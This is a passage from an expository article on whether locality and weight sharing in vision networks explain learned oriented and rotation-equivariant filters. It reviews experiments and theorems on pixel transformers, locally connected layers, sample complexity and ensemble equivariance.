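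The other shuffle moved pixels anywhere in the image. The Mixer's performance dropped by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. Tolstikhin and colleagues stress how much better the Mixer held up, but its drop is just as informative. After a global shuffle, each "patch" contains 256 pixels from all over the photograph, arranged differently in each patch. A filter that suits one patch has no particular use on the next, yet the network must apply it to all 196. A fully connected network would have lost nothing, so the drop shows how much the Mixer relies on the image structure built into its patches.

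Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) shuffled pixels more gradually in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*. They swapped the same pairs of pixels in every image and trained a vision transformer with 16 by 16 pixel patches on these images.

| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
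| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came with the last swaps. After 20,000 swaps, about 10,000 pixels were still in place, or roughly 52 per patch, which is enough to preserve a coarse version of the photograph. Swaps between distant pixels did more harm than swaps between close ones. By comparison, removing the position embeddings, which encode how the patches are arranged, lowered accuracy only to 81.2%.

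After the shuffle, the pixels in a patch are no longer neighbours, and the shared filters no longer receive similar content from different patches. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the damage to weight sharing is a large part of the problem. Their main experiment, which removes local patches but keeps weight sharing, supports this.

### Transformers on single pixels

In that experiment, every pixel is its own patch. The first layer multiplies each pixel's three colour values by the same matrix to produce a longer list of values, and the network adds a learned position embedding. The architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels would not affect how well the network learns.

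The computation required for self-attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so Nguyen and colleagues used small images. They compared single-pixel patches with 2 by 2 pixel patches.

| Dataset | Model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, reduced | Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced | Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
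| ImageNet, reduced | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The single-pixel versions did better in every case. They also did better at recognising flower species, estimating depth and generating images, although the image generator worked on a compressed version of each image rather than raw pixels.

The improvement is not strong evidence against locality, because a 2 by 2 patch builds in very little locality, and single pixels give the network four times as many elements to process, which takes more computation. It matters more that a network with no built-in neighbourhoods reached these accuracies. With ordinary training, Neyshabur's fully connected network was less accurate even on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories to CIFAR-100's hundred. The pixel transformer differs from that network in many ways, one of which is that it uses the same weights for all pixels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that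 locality is unnecessary, but that removing both locality and weight sharing is "not yet feasible".

Their conclusion is about accuracy, which doesn't show whether the pixel transformer learns an oriented feature family, a set of units that detect the same edge at many angles. Its first layer cannot contain oriented filters, because each filter has only three weights, one per colour. Any sensitivity to edges has to come from self-attention between pixels in later layers, where the connections change with each image.

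### Equivariance after training

Convolutional layers guarantee equivariance to shifts, at least in principle. If training can produce the same property in networks without that guarantee, the sharing of weights at every pixel matters less. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how close trained networks come to it. For a network $f$ and an image $x$, they calculated

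$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T'_{-t}\, f(T_t\, x),$$

where $T_t$ shifts the image by a distance $t$ and $T'_{-t}$ undoes the corresponding shift in the output. For a perfectly equivariant network this Lie derivative is zero. The scores that a classifier gives to its categories have no position, so for them $T'$ does nothing and the derivative is simply how fast the scores change as the image begins to move. Gruver and colleagues squared its length, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images.

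They applied this to 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers. More accurate networks had lower equivariance error. Among networks with similar accuracy, the convolutional ones did not differ significantly from the others. The pattern held for shifts of up to 10 pixels and for small rotations and shears, to which standard convolutional networks have no built-in equivariance.

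Convolutional networks fall short of their guarantee because of aliasing, which occurs when a layer samples a pattern too coarsely to represent it. Suppose a photograph contains stripes 17 pixels apart and a filter acts every 16 pixels. From one position to the next, the stripes advance by $16/17$ of a cycle, which looks the same as moving back by $1/17$, so the outputs form a wave 17 positions long. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, this wave moves one position to the left, or 16 pixels in the wrong direction. In convolutional networks, this error comes from layers that reduce resolution and from nonlinear functions, which create finer detail than the grid can represent.

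In vision transformers and Mixers, the patch embedding was the largest single source of error. A large error is expected from a layer with a stride of 16 or 32 pixels, and it doesn't show that the filters within a patch lack shifted copies. If an embedding had an edge detector for each column of the patch, shifting the image by one pixel would move the activity from one channel to the next. This orderly change would count as an error because the calculation requires each channel's own map to shift with the image.

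The overall comparison has a similar limit. Scores that barely change when an image moves are a sign of invariance, but a network can be invariant without having matching filters at every position. For example, a network that ignored its input would have no equivariance error. The link with accuracy rules out that case for good classifiers, but only examining their filters can show how they keep their scores stable.

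Gruver and colleagues found that larger models, more training images and better training procedures often reduced equivariance error more than a blurring step that other researchers had designed to prevent aliasing in a ResNet. Some of these procedures, such as blending pairs of images, had no obvious connection with shifts. All the networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike their training data. This gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for vision transformers.

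These results suggest that a network doesn't need to share weights at every pixel to respond consistently to small shifts. They don't extend to networks that share no weights, because even the transformers and Mixers in the survey apply one set of embedding filters across the whole image.

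## What local connections and shared weights each change

Locally connected networks are a cleaner test of weight sharing than vision transformers and Mixers, which still apply one set of embedding filters to every patch. A locally connected layer keeps the small neighbourhoods of a convolutional layer but not its weight sharing. Comparing it with a fully connected layer shows the effect of locality, and with a convolutional layer, the effect of sharing.

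### Oriented units without shared filters

There is good reason to expect a locally connected layer to learn oriented filters. Sparse coding and ICA learned them from windows 12 or 16 pixels wide, with separate weights for every unit, and a local unit receives input from a similar window. The unit stays in one place, so it gets only one patch from each photograph, but one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images still provides about three times as many patches as the 400,000 presentations that Olshausen and Field used. Even the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 outnumber the 17,595 patches in Bell and Sejnowski's experiment. The main uncertainty is the objective, because classification training does not explicitly reward sparse or independent outputs.

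The most direct evidence comes from *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025). In the visual cortex of primates, neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, so the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. A convolutional layer cannot develop such a map because it has the same filters at every position. Lu and colleagues built "all-topographic" networks, whose units do not share filters, and these developed smooth orientation maps as well as maps of selectivity for object categories. The networks also devoted more processing to the informative parts of the image, which a layer with identical filters everywhere cannot do in the same way.

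Units can therefore become oriented without having identical filters. The maps are weaker evidence about networks in which nothing pushes units to be similar. Neighbours in a smooth map resemble one another, and any part of training that pulls their weights together acts as a soft form of weight sharing. A map of preferred angles also doesn't show whether units with different angles have otherwise matching filters, as members of an oriented feature family do.

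Other work on locally connected networks mostly reports accuracy. For example, in *Activation Learning by Local Competitions*, Zhou (2022) trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a rule that uses only information available at each connection. Networks with 5 by 5 pixel neighbourhoods had an error rate of about 37%, while a fully connected version did not converge with the same settings. Locality clearly helped, but Zhou does not show what filters the local layers learned.

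### Approximate sharing in the cortex

The visual cortex has oriented cells without literal weight sharing, but its cells might still come to have similar weights. Pogodin and colleagues looked for how this could happen in a brain. Their network alternates between ordinary learning, during which the filters at different positions diverge, and a sleep-like phase that makes them similar again.

During the sleep phase, the units that should match all receive the same input pattern $x$. If unit $i$ has weights $w_i$ and output $z_i$, and $\bar z$ is the average output of the group, the weights change according to

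$$\Delta w_i \propto -(z_i - \bar z)\,x - \gamma\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{start}}).$$

The first term lowers the response of any unit that responds more strongly than the average and raises the response of any unit that responds less. The second keeps the weights from straying far from their values at the start of the phase, with $\gamma$ setting its strength. After many patterns with covariance matrix $C$, the weights settle at

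$$w_i = (C + \gamma I)^{-1}\big(C\,\bar w^{\text{start}} + \gamma\, w_i^{\text{start}}\big),$$

where $\bar w^{\text{start}}$ is the group's average filter. Along a direction in which the patterns have variance $\lambda$, a unit's difference from the average shrinks to a fraction $\gamma/(\lambda+\gamma)$ of its former size. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, about 1% of the difference remains. If the patterns never vary in some direction, differences in that direction remain untouched, so the sleep patterns have to be varied.

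Sideways connections within each layer supply the common input. They link every $k$-th neuron, where $k$ is the width of a filter, and make the linked neurons equally active. The activity pattern then repeats every $k$ neurons, so all the units in a group receive the same input. In two dimensions there are $k^2$ groups, so a layer with 3 by 3 filters has up to nine versions of each filter instead of one. The scheme also requires filters of the same size in every layer and an earlier brain area that can generate repeating patterns for the first layer.

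In simulations of a single layer, the weights became nearly convolutional within a few hundred steps. For the deep networks, which were 20-layer ResNets, Pogodin and colleagues skipped the sleep dynamics and set each group's weights to their average. The accuracies below therefore test periodic averaging, not the proposed brain circuit. TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 categories.

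| Connections and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% |
| Locally connected | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| Locally connected, 4 shifted copies of each image | 82.9% | 52.1% | 31.9% |
| Locally connected, 16 shifted copies | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Locally connected, weights averaged every 100 batches | 82.0% | 52.8% | 37.1% |
| Locally connected, weights averaged after every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% |

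Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In Neyshabur's much shallower networks, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about one point, so sharing seems to matter more for accuracy in deep networks. Training on shifted copies of the images recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it, even with 16 copies. Averaging the filters after every batch, which is nearly the same as sharing weights, almost restored convolutional accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and exceeded it on TinyImageNet. Averaging every 100 batches is a more informative test because the filters can differ in between. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on TinyImageNet but little of it on CIFAR-10.

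It is less clear that the cortex needs matching filters. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, treats weight sharing as a crude approximation of the layout and local connections of early visual cortex. The review *What and Where* presents variation in feature sensitivity from place to place as a core organising principle of the visual system. If that is right, averaging filters across the whole visual field would erase differences that the brain keeps. But Pogodin and colleagues report that their averaging improved the match between locally connected networks and recordings from the brain's object-recognition pathway. Both could be true if cortical filters differ systematically but are similar enough for averaging to be a good approximation.

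### How many examples each constraint saves

Shifted copies of images help a locally connected network because each unit can then learn from features that would otherwise have appeared elsewhere. Theorists have calculated how much local connections and weight sharing reduce the number of examples needed on artificial tasks. The proofs rely on the symmetry of fully connected networks under rotations of the input space.

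Li and colleagues used this symmetry to separate convolutional from fully connected networks. In a task of the kind they studied, the $n$ pixels are independent Gaussian noise, and the label depends on which half of the image has the larger sum of squares:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \le n/2} x_i^2 \;-\! \sum_{i > n/2} x_i^2 .$$

A convolutional network can square each pixel and add up each half of the image with only a few weights, however large the image is. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights learns the task equally well after any rotation of the input space. Rotation turns the two halves of an $n$-pixel image into two perpendicular sets of $n/2$ directions. White Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so only the labels provide information about which division is correct. Specifying one such division takes $(n/2)^2$ numbers,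 or 262,144 for a 32 by 32 image, and each label provides at most one bit of information. The number of examples the fully connected network needs therefore grows at least in proportion to $n^2$.

This task has little to do with recognising objects, because the label depends on every pixel and nothing moves. It also can't separate the effects of locality and sharing. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task that resembles a photograph of an object against an irrelevant background. Each image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels:

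1. Choose one of the $k$ patches at random, and choose a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Put the pattern $y\,w^*$ in that patch, where $w^*$ is a fixed, unknown pattern whose squared values add up to 1.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel in the image.

The network has to output the sign of the pattern, wherever it appears. All three versions have $k$ hidden units and add up their outputs. In the fully connected version, each unit receives all $kd$ pixels. In the locally connected version, each unit receives one patch and has its own $d$ weights. In the convolutional version, each unit also receives one patch, but all units share the same $d$ weights. The activation function is a soft threshold, which outputs zero if the magnitude of a unit's summed input is below an adjustable cut-off $b$ and otherwise moves the input towards zero by $b$.

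The table shows how the number of examples grows, with a calculation for a 32 by 32 image divided into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The calculation sets $\sigma^2 = 1$ and omits constants and logarithms. The proofs assume large $k$ and $d$, and the proof for the convolutional network also assumes weak noise, so only the ratios are meaningful.

| Layer | Examples needed | With $k = 16$, $d = 64$ |
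|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least $\sigma^2 k^2 d$ | 16,384 |
| Locally connected | At least $\sigma^2 kd$, at most $\sigma^2 k(k+d)$ | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | At most $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | 80 |

(A summary of one theorem in the paper prints $k^2d$ as the lower bound for locally connected networks, but the proof gives $kd$.)

Local connections and weight sharing each reduce the number of training images needed by a factor of about $k$. Without sharing, a network has to learn the pattern separately in each patch, and only one image in $k$ shows it there. A local unit has $d$ weights to find, so it needs about $\sigma^2 d$ images with the pattern in its patch. A fully connected unit has to search all $kd$ pixels, so it needs about $\sigma^2 kd$ such images. Multiplying by $k$ gives lower bounds on the total number of images of about $\sigma^2 kd$ for the local network and $\sigma^2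 k^2 d$ for the fully connected one.

The convolutional network's rate contains $k + d$ instead of $d$ because of the way gradient descent starts. At first the shared filter can't tell which patch holds the pattern, so it learns from all of them. After one step on $m$ images, it is roughly proportional to

$$w^* + \sigma\sqrt{k/m}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance 1 in each pixel. The factor $\sqrt k$ comes from adding up the noise of $k$ patches. This filter resembles $w^*$ only weakly, but its response to the patch with the pattern already stands out. Raising the cut-off $b$ silences the other patches, and in the next step the filter learns only from the right ones, which removes the factor $\sqrt k$. With 16 patches, the noise falls to a quarter. Lahoti and colleagues regard the extra $k$ as a product of this analysis, and possibly a price of using gradient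 descent.

The experiments are limited but agree with the theory. With 10 or 20 patches of 10 or 20 pixels, locally connected networks needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as convolutional ones to reach a similar error. Fully connected networks appeared to need many more still, but this result is extrapolated because measuring it directly would have taken too much computation.

Lahoti and colleagues proved their upper bound for locally connected networks by showing that gradient descent brings every unit's filter into line with the same pattern $w^*$. The network ends up with approximate copies of one filter at all $k$ positions, even though nothing forces the filters to match. Weight sharing isn't needed for this, but it reduces the number of training examples needed by a factor of about $k$. The proof assumes that the pattern is equally likely to appear in every patch, which is only approximately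 true of photographs. The task also has just one pattern, of arbitrary shape, so the result doesn't show whether the filters will be edge detectors or come in several orientations.

Shifted copies of the training images help for the same reason. If every image appeared with its pattern in each of the $k$ patches, each local unit would receive as many examples of the pattern as the shared filter does. A few random shifts provide only part of this benefit, as in Pogodin and colleagues' experiments.

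### Starting from a convolutional network

The lower bounds for fully connected networks assume random starting weights. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when a fully connected network starts from convolutional weights instead. A fully connected layer can reproduce a convolutional one exactly, so the conversion leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but afterwards every weight is free to change.

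In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images), without data augmentation. Its weights were saved at intervals and converted to fully connected form, and each converted network was trained for another 100 epochs at a lower learning rate.

| Epochs of convolutional training before conversion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No conversion: fully connected from an ordinary random start | About 55% to 57.5% |
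| 0 | About 62.5% |
| About 20 | Above 72% |
| 150 | About 72% |

The fully connected network that started from a partly trained convolutional one did better than the convolutional network at its best. Test accuracy rose throughout the second stage of training in every case, so removing the constraints did not return the network to the poor solutions that fully connected networks usually find. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional constraints are mainly useful early in training, when they guide the network to a rare region of good solutions. The results were similar with the Adam optimizer and with AlexNet, a larger network, on CIFAR-100.

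The weights also stayed close to a convolution. To measure this, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided each filter's weights into local ones, inside the original neighbourhood, and off-local ones, outside it, and calculated

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{off-local}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

the length of the vector of off-local weights divided by the length of the vector of all weights. It never exceeded 8%, which means that the off-local weights made up less than 1% of the sum of squares. The later the conversion, the smaller $\delta$ became. The local weights hardly changed during the second stage, so the copies at different positions remained nearly identical without a rule to keep them so.

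In an ordinary fully connected network, $\delta$ was about 97%. Much of this contrast comes from the starting weights. Nearly all of an ordinary network's weights are off-local, and they start as random numbers, while a converted network's off-local weights start at zero. d'Ascoli and colleagues used no penalty on the size of the weights, and without a penalty, gradient descent does little to remove random weights that don't affect the training error. The comparison therefore shows that training rarely moves a network far from where it started, either toward local connectivity or away from it.

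When d'Ascoli and colleagues visualized the off-local weights that did develop, sharp silhouettes of objects from the training images appeared around the local filters, most clearly in networks converted after a moderate amount of convolutional training. These weights act as templates for whole objects. They were useless for classification by themselves, but raised accuracy when combined with the local filters. The local filters persisted through training even though the network was free to use the whole image.

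The network converted at epoch 0 is the most surprising case. Its filters were still random, yet it ended at least five points above the ordinary fully connected network. If its local weights also barely changed afterwards, this advantage did not come from edge detectors, which suggests that local, repeated filters can be useful before they have any particular shape. That would fit Chowers and Weiss's finding that a convolutional network with a frozen random first layer does nearly as well as a fully trained one.

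Neyshabur reads the experiment as evidence that stochastic gradient descent has difficulty reaching convolutional solutions from a fully connected start. The experiment does not show which constraint is responsible, because conversion removes locality and sharing together. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest removing only sharing as a less demanding variation. This would also show whether matching copies persist when the units remain local.

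### Narrow layers and round filters

Local connections and weight sharing don't guarantee oriented filters, even in a network trained on photographs. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, found that the number of units in a layer can determine whether its filters are oriented or round. They wanted to explain why the retina's output cells have round receptive fields, with a centre and an opposing surround, while cells in the visual cortex have oriented ones. The optic nerve, which connects the two, has relatively few fibres.

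Lindsey and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its first two layers represented the retina and the later ones the brain. Each convolutional layer had 9 by 9 filters and 32 channels, except that the number of channels in the second layer varied. To find a unit's receptive field in pixels, they started with a blank image and calculated how much a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activity.

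| Channels in the second layer | Receptive fields in the second layer | Receptive fields in the third layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Mostly oriented | No centre-surround fields |
| 4, 2 or 1 | Centre and surround | Mostly oriented |

Every version shared its weights across positions, so sharing cannot explain the difference. Narrowing one layer moved the oriented filters to the next layer. When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, both developed round receptive fields, and oriented fields appeared in the first wide layer after them. The pattern held for networks with at least one convolutional layer after the narrow one.

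Symmetric whitening suggests why this happens. It also gives round filters and, like a layer with a single channel, has one output per pixel. The single channel has to pass on everything that later layers need. A filter with a bright left half and a dark right half does not respond to horizontal stripes, so a layer with only that filter would lose them. A round filter responds to stripes at every angle. A wide layer has room for a separate filter for each angle.

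The oriented units in the third layer combined input from the round ones. A typical unit received input from a row of centre-surround units along its preferred edge, with positive weights from those that responded to light on the bright side and negative weights from those of the opposite type. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement for the cortex. Examining only a narrow early layer could therefore miss oriented detectors that form in the next layer.

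Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether round filters depend on weight sharing. They replaced the first two layers with locally connected ones, which limits the number of units without limiting the number of different filters. Centre-surround receptive fields appeared again, in two clusters, one for light centres and one for dark centres. The locally connected layers therefore formed groups of similar filters across positions without weight sharing.

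The locally connected control still depended partly on weight sharing. The network had too many weights to train from scratch, so Lindsey and colleagues first trained the convolutional version without a narrow layer, then replaced its first two layers with locally connected ones and continued training. The later layers were still convolutional, so they treated every position alike. A unit whose output meant something different from its neighbours' would have been of little use to those layers, which may have encouraged the units to match.

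### Local connections that fit the input

Local connections could help only because they reduce the number of weights, in which case any equally small set of inputs would work as well. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) tests this by comparing units that receive neighbouring inputs with units that receive the same number of inputs chosen at random. Only the choice of inputs differs, so the comparison separates the effect of locality from the effects of weight sharing and the number of connections.

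Their networks were recurrent, meaning that units also receive input from one another over time. Each unit had several internal memories that faded at different speeds, and a small neural network combined these with the current input. The researchers could therefore make the units more or less complex without changing their connections. They used three datasets:

- spoken digits, where neighbouring inputs are similar sound frequencies;
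- hand gestures recorded by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness, with inputs grouped by direction of motion;
- CIFAR-10 pictures moved in front of an event camera, where neighbouring inputs are nearby pixels.

Connecting each unit to neighbouring inputs gave higher accuracy than connecting it to random ones if the grouping suited the task. Grouping by direction of motion helped with gestures but not with the CIFAR-10 pictures, which all moved in the same ways whatever they showed. Grouping by position in the image helped with the pictures but not with the gestures. For the spoken digits and the gestures, Adorante and colleagues also scrambled the order of the inputs before assigning them to units. This kept the number and overlap of each unit's connections but destroyed the neighbourhoods, and the advantage disappeared.

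Restricting connections therefore helps because nearby inputs in the data are related. The advantage shrank as the units became more complex. For the most complex units, it vanished on the spoken digits, but a small gap remained on the gestures. Ordinary units in image networks compute one weighted sum, so they are at the simple end of this range.

Adorante and colleagues also gave every unit all the frequency channels of the spoken digits. These networks had more weights but were less accurate on test data, with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. An $\ell_1$ penalty recovered part of the lost accuracy and drove most weights to zero. In the network they displayed, the remaining weights were concentrated in limited frequency bands. As in Neyshabur's experiment on photographs, this grouping must have come from the data. But the bands were broad and overlapping, and accuracy stayed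 well below that of networks with built-in neighbourhoods. The study doesn't test for oriented filters.

### The choices that wiring leaves open

Lahoti and colleagues' proofs provide an exact way to separate the two constraints. For each type of layer, they identify the rotations of the input space that make no difference to gradient descent. The more such rotations a layer has, the less its wiring determines about its filters. The last column counts the independent angles needed to specify one of these rotations for an image of 16 patches with 64 pixels each.

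| Layer | Rotations that make no difference | Independent angles |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Any rotation of all the pixels together | 523,776 |
| Locally connected | A separate rotation within each patch | 32,256 |
| Convolutional | The same rotation within every patch | 2,016 |

Local connections rule out rotations that mix pixels from different patches. Those rotations would turn a small filter into a pattern covering the whole image, so locality limits how far a filter can extend. Weight sharing rules out rotations that differ from patch to patch, so filters at different positions must match.

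The remaining 2,016 angles describe rotations within a patch. Some of these turn an edge detector into a shapeless pattern, and others turn a vertical edge detector into a horizontal one. Neither this kind of convolutional layer nor a locally connected layer favours any of these rotations. The neighbourhoods in real convolutional layers overlap, which breaks the exact symmetry but does not single out any angle. The choice of an edge over a shapeless pattern, and of one angle over another, has to come from the photographs, the labels or a training method that treats some directions in pixel space differently from others.

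## Where the rotated copies come from

Weight sharing and local connections do not determine the angle of a filter. Rotational symmetry in the images might lead a network to learn copies of a filter at different angles, as translation symmetry leads networks without weight sharing to learn copies at different positions. But photographs are less symmetric under rotation than under shifts, and symmetry alone does not guarantee that any single network contains a whole family.

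### The symmetry argument

Let $A$ stand for all the weights of a classifier and $f_A(x)$ for the scores it gives to the categories for an image $x$. To rotate the network by an angle $g$, one rotates every first-layer filter and the spatial layout of the later weights. The rotated network, $g\cdot A$, responds to rotated images exactly as the original network responds to the originals:

$$f_{g\cdot A}(g\cdot x) = f_A(x).$$

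The symmetry argument has three premises:

1. Rotated images are as common as the originals and have the same labels.
2. The architecture allows the rotated weights.
3. Training is as likely to start from any set of weights as from its rotated version, and the training rule treats the two alike.

If $\ell$ is the error on one image and the angle brackets denote an average over images $x$ and their labels $y$, the average error of the rotated network is

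$$L(g\cdot A) = \langle \ell(f_{g\cdot A}(x),y)\rangle = \langle \ell(f_{g\cdot A}(g\cdot x),y)\rangle = \langle \ell(f_A(x),y)\rangle = L(A).$$

The middle step replaces $x$ with $g\cdot x$, which leaves the average unchanged because an image and its rotated copy are equally common. The two networks are therefore equally good. Since training also treats them alike, it is equally likely to produce either one.

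A fully connected layer allows any weights, so it always satisfies the premise about architecture. A convolutional layer with square filters satisfies it for quarter turns. Independent Gaussian starting weights and ordinary gradient descent satisfy the premise about training. The Adam optimiser does too, at least for quarter turns, because they only rearrange pixels.

The argument applies to whole networks. If a network has a vertical edge detector and later layers that use it, a network with a horizontal edge detector and later layers rotated to match does equally well. Rotating only one filter could make the network worse. The argument is also consistent with a layer whose 16 filters are all vertical edge detectors, as long as training is equally likely to produce a layer with 16 horizontal ones.

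### Averages over many networks

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, made a version of this argument into a theorem about ensembles. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Its output is the average of their outputs:

$$\bar f(x) = \langle f_A(x)\rangle_A .$$

Randomly rotating the training images keeps the weights $A$ and their rotated copy $g\cdot A$ equally likely throughout training. The network's average output over all possible training runs, $\bar f$, therefore satisfies $\bar f(g\cdot x) = \bar f(x)$. This holds for networks of any width and for images unlike the training data, but a finite ensemble satisfies it only approximately.

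Most individual networks do not have this property. For example, suppose half the networks in an ensemble have only vertical edge detectors and the other half have only horizontal ones. The average can treat the two directions equally even though no single network does.

To test the theorem, Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits rotated by random quarter turns. In one ensemble, each filter covered a set of pixels that stays the same under quarter turns. In two others, the filters also covered corner pixels that break this symmetry. They rotated each test image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted how many of the four versions the ensemble classified the same way as the original. A perfectly invariant ensemble scores 4.

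| Filter shape and starting weights | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric shape | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric shape, corner weights start at zero | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric shape, corner weights start at random | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The order of the scores agrees with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why the asymmetric ensembles also came close to 4. The networks had never trained on photographs, so their consistency on CIFAR-10 did not come from having seen similar images at every angle.

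Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, had already proved the result for infinitely wide networks. When such networks train on squared error, their average output after time $t$ has a formula:

$$\mu_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,Y .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training images and labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on image $x'$ changes the output for image $x$. Written without arguments, $\Theta$ is the matrix of these values for all pairs of training images. For a fully connected network, rotating both images leaves the kernel unchanged. Rotating the whole augmented training set only reorders its images, so the average output is the same for a test image and its rotated copy.

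*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, in the infinite-width limit, augmentation gives ordinary networks the same average output as networks with built-in rotation symmetry. But features hardly change during training in this limit. An ensemble can therefore respond equally to every rotation while its members' filters are still close to random noise, so a symmetric output is not evidence of an oriented feature family.

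### Why one network would contain several copies

A single network can contain a whole family only if something makes its units differ. In sparse coding and ICA, the objective does this. Two identical basis functions in sparse coding can't reconstruct any more of an image than one can, and two identical filters in ICA would have completely dependent outputs, which its objective penalizes.

A classifier's objective has no such term, but its later layers may need features at several angles. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found circle detectors that combine curve detectors of different orientations. The network also combines units that respond to a boundary between two colours at various angles into units that detect a spot of one colour surrounded by the other. These connections show that the network uses the rotated copies together, but not that the copies formed because of this use.

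A layer also needs enough units. When Lindsey and colleagues narrowed a layer to a few channels, its filters became round, and oriented filters appeared only in the next wide layer. The number of units a family needs depends on the symmetry of the feature. A line looks the same after half a turn, a cross-hatched texture after a quarter turn, and a curve only after a full turn. With copies spaced 15 degrees apart, a complete family therefore has 24 curve detectors, 12 line detectors or 6 cross-hatch detectors.

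### From a symmetric function to matching filters

If a single network gives the same output for every rotation of an image, its filters may have to come in matching sets. This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the filter of unit $i$, $b_i$ its bias, $a_i$ its output weight and $\sigma$ the activation function. Rotating the image by $g$ has the same effect as rotating every filter the other way:

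$$f(g\cdot x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma\big((g^{-1}\cdot w_i)\cdot x + b_i\big).$$

If $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$ for every image, both sums describe the same function. Suppose only one set of units can produce this function, apart from their order. Then rotating all the filters must give back the same set, so the layer must contain a rotated copy of each filter with the same bias and output weight. Under quarter turns, a filter with no rotational symmetry comes in a set of four, a line detector comes in a pair, and a round filter is its own rotated copy.

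In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a general version for networks of any depth. They assume identifiability, meaning that two sets of weights give the same function only if they differ by simple changes, such as reordering the units within a layer. Under this assumption, if the whole network is equivariant, then transforming the image rearranges the units in each layer, possibly changing their scale or sign.

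Unused units are an exception. The function $-2\sigma(x_1+x_2)$ stays the same when the two pixels swap places. A network could compute it with one unit and also contain a second unit, with weights 2 and 3, that has no effect on the output. The second unit breaks the symmetry of the layer, but setting its weights to zero restores the symmetry without changing the function.

Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with some activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent. It remains an open problem for deep networks with ReLU, the common activation function $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$. One difficulty is that $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, so two units with opposite filters can pass a signal on as if there were no activation function. Different sets of filters can then compute the same function.

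The theorem doesn't require oriented filters even where it applies, because a network with only round filters also satisfies it. It also assumes exact symmetry, while ordinary image classifiers do much worse on photographs at unusual angles. The invariance of the whole network therefore can't explain the rotated families in InceptionV1.

### The pixel grid and the photographs

A square pixel grid has eight symmetries: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the mirror image of each. A 90-degree rotation moves the pixel at $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$, which is another pixel. A 45-degree rotation moves the pixel at $(1,0)$ to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which lies between pixels. A filter whose only non-zero weight is at $(1,0)$ therefore has no exact copy at 45 degrees, though a smooth filter several pixels wide has a close one.

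The argument from exact symmetry therefore explains, at best, copies 90 degrees apart and their mirror images. Families with finer spacing, such as InceptionV1's ten curve detectors, depend on an approximate symmetry.

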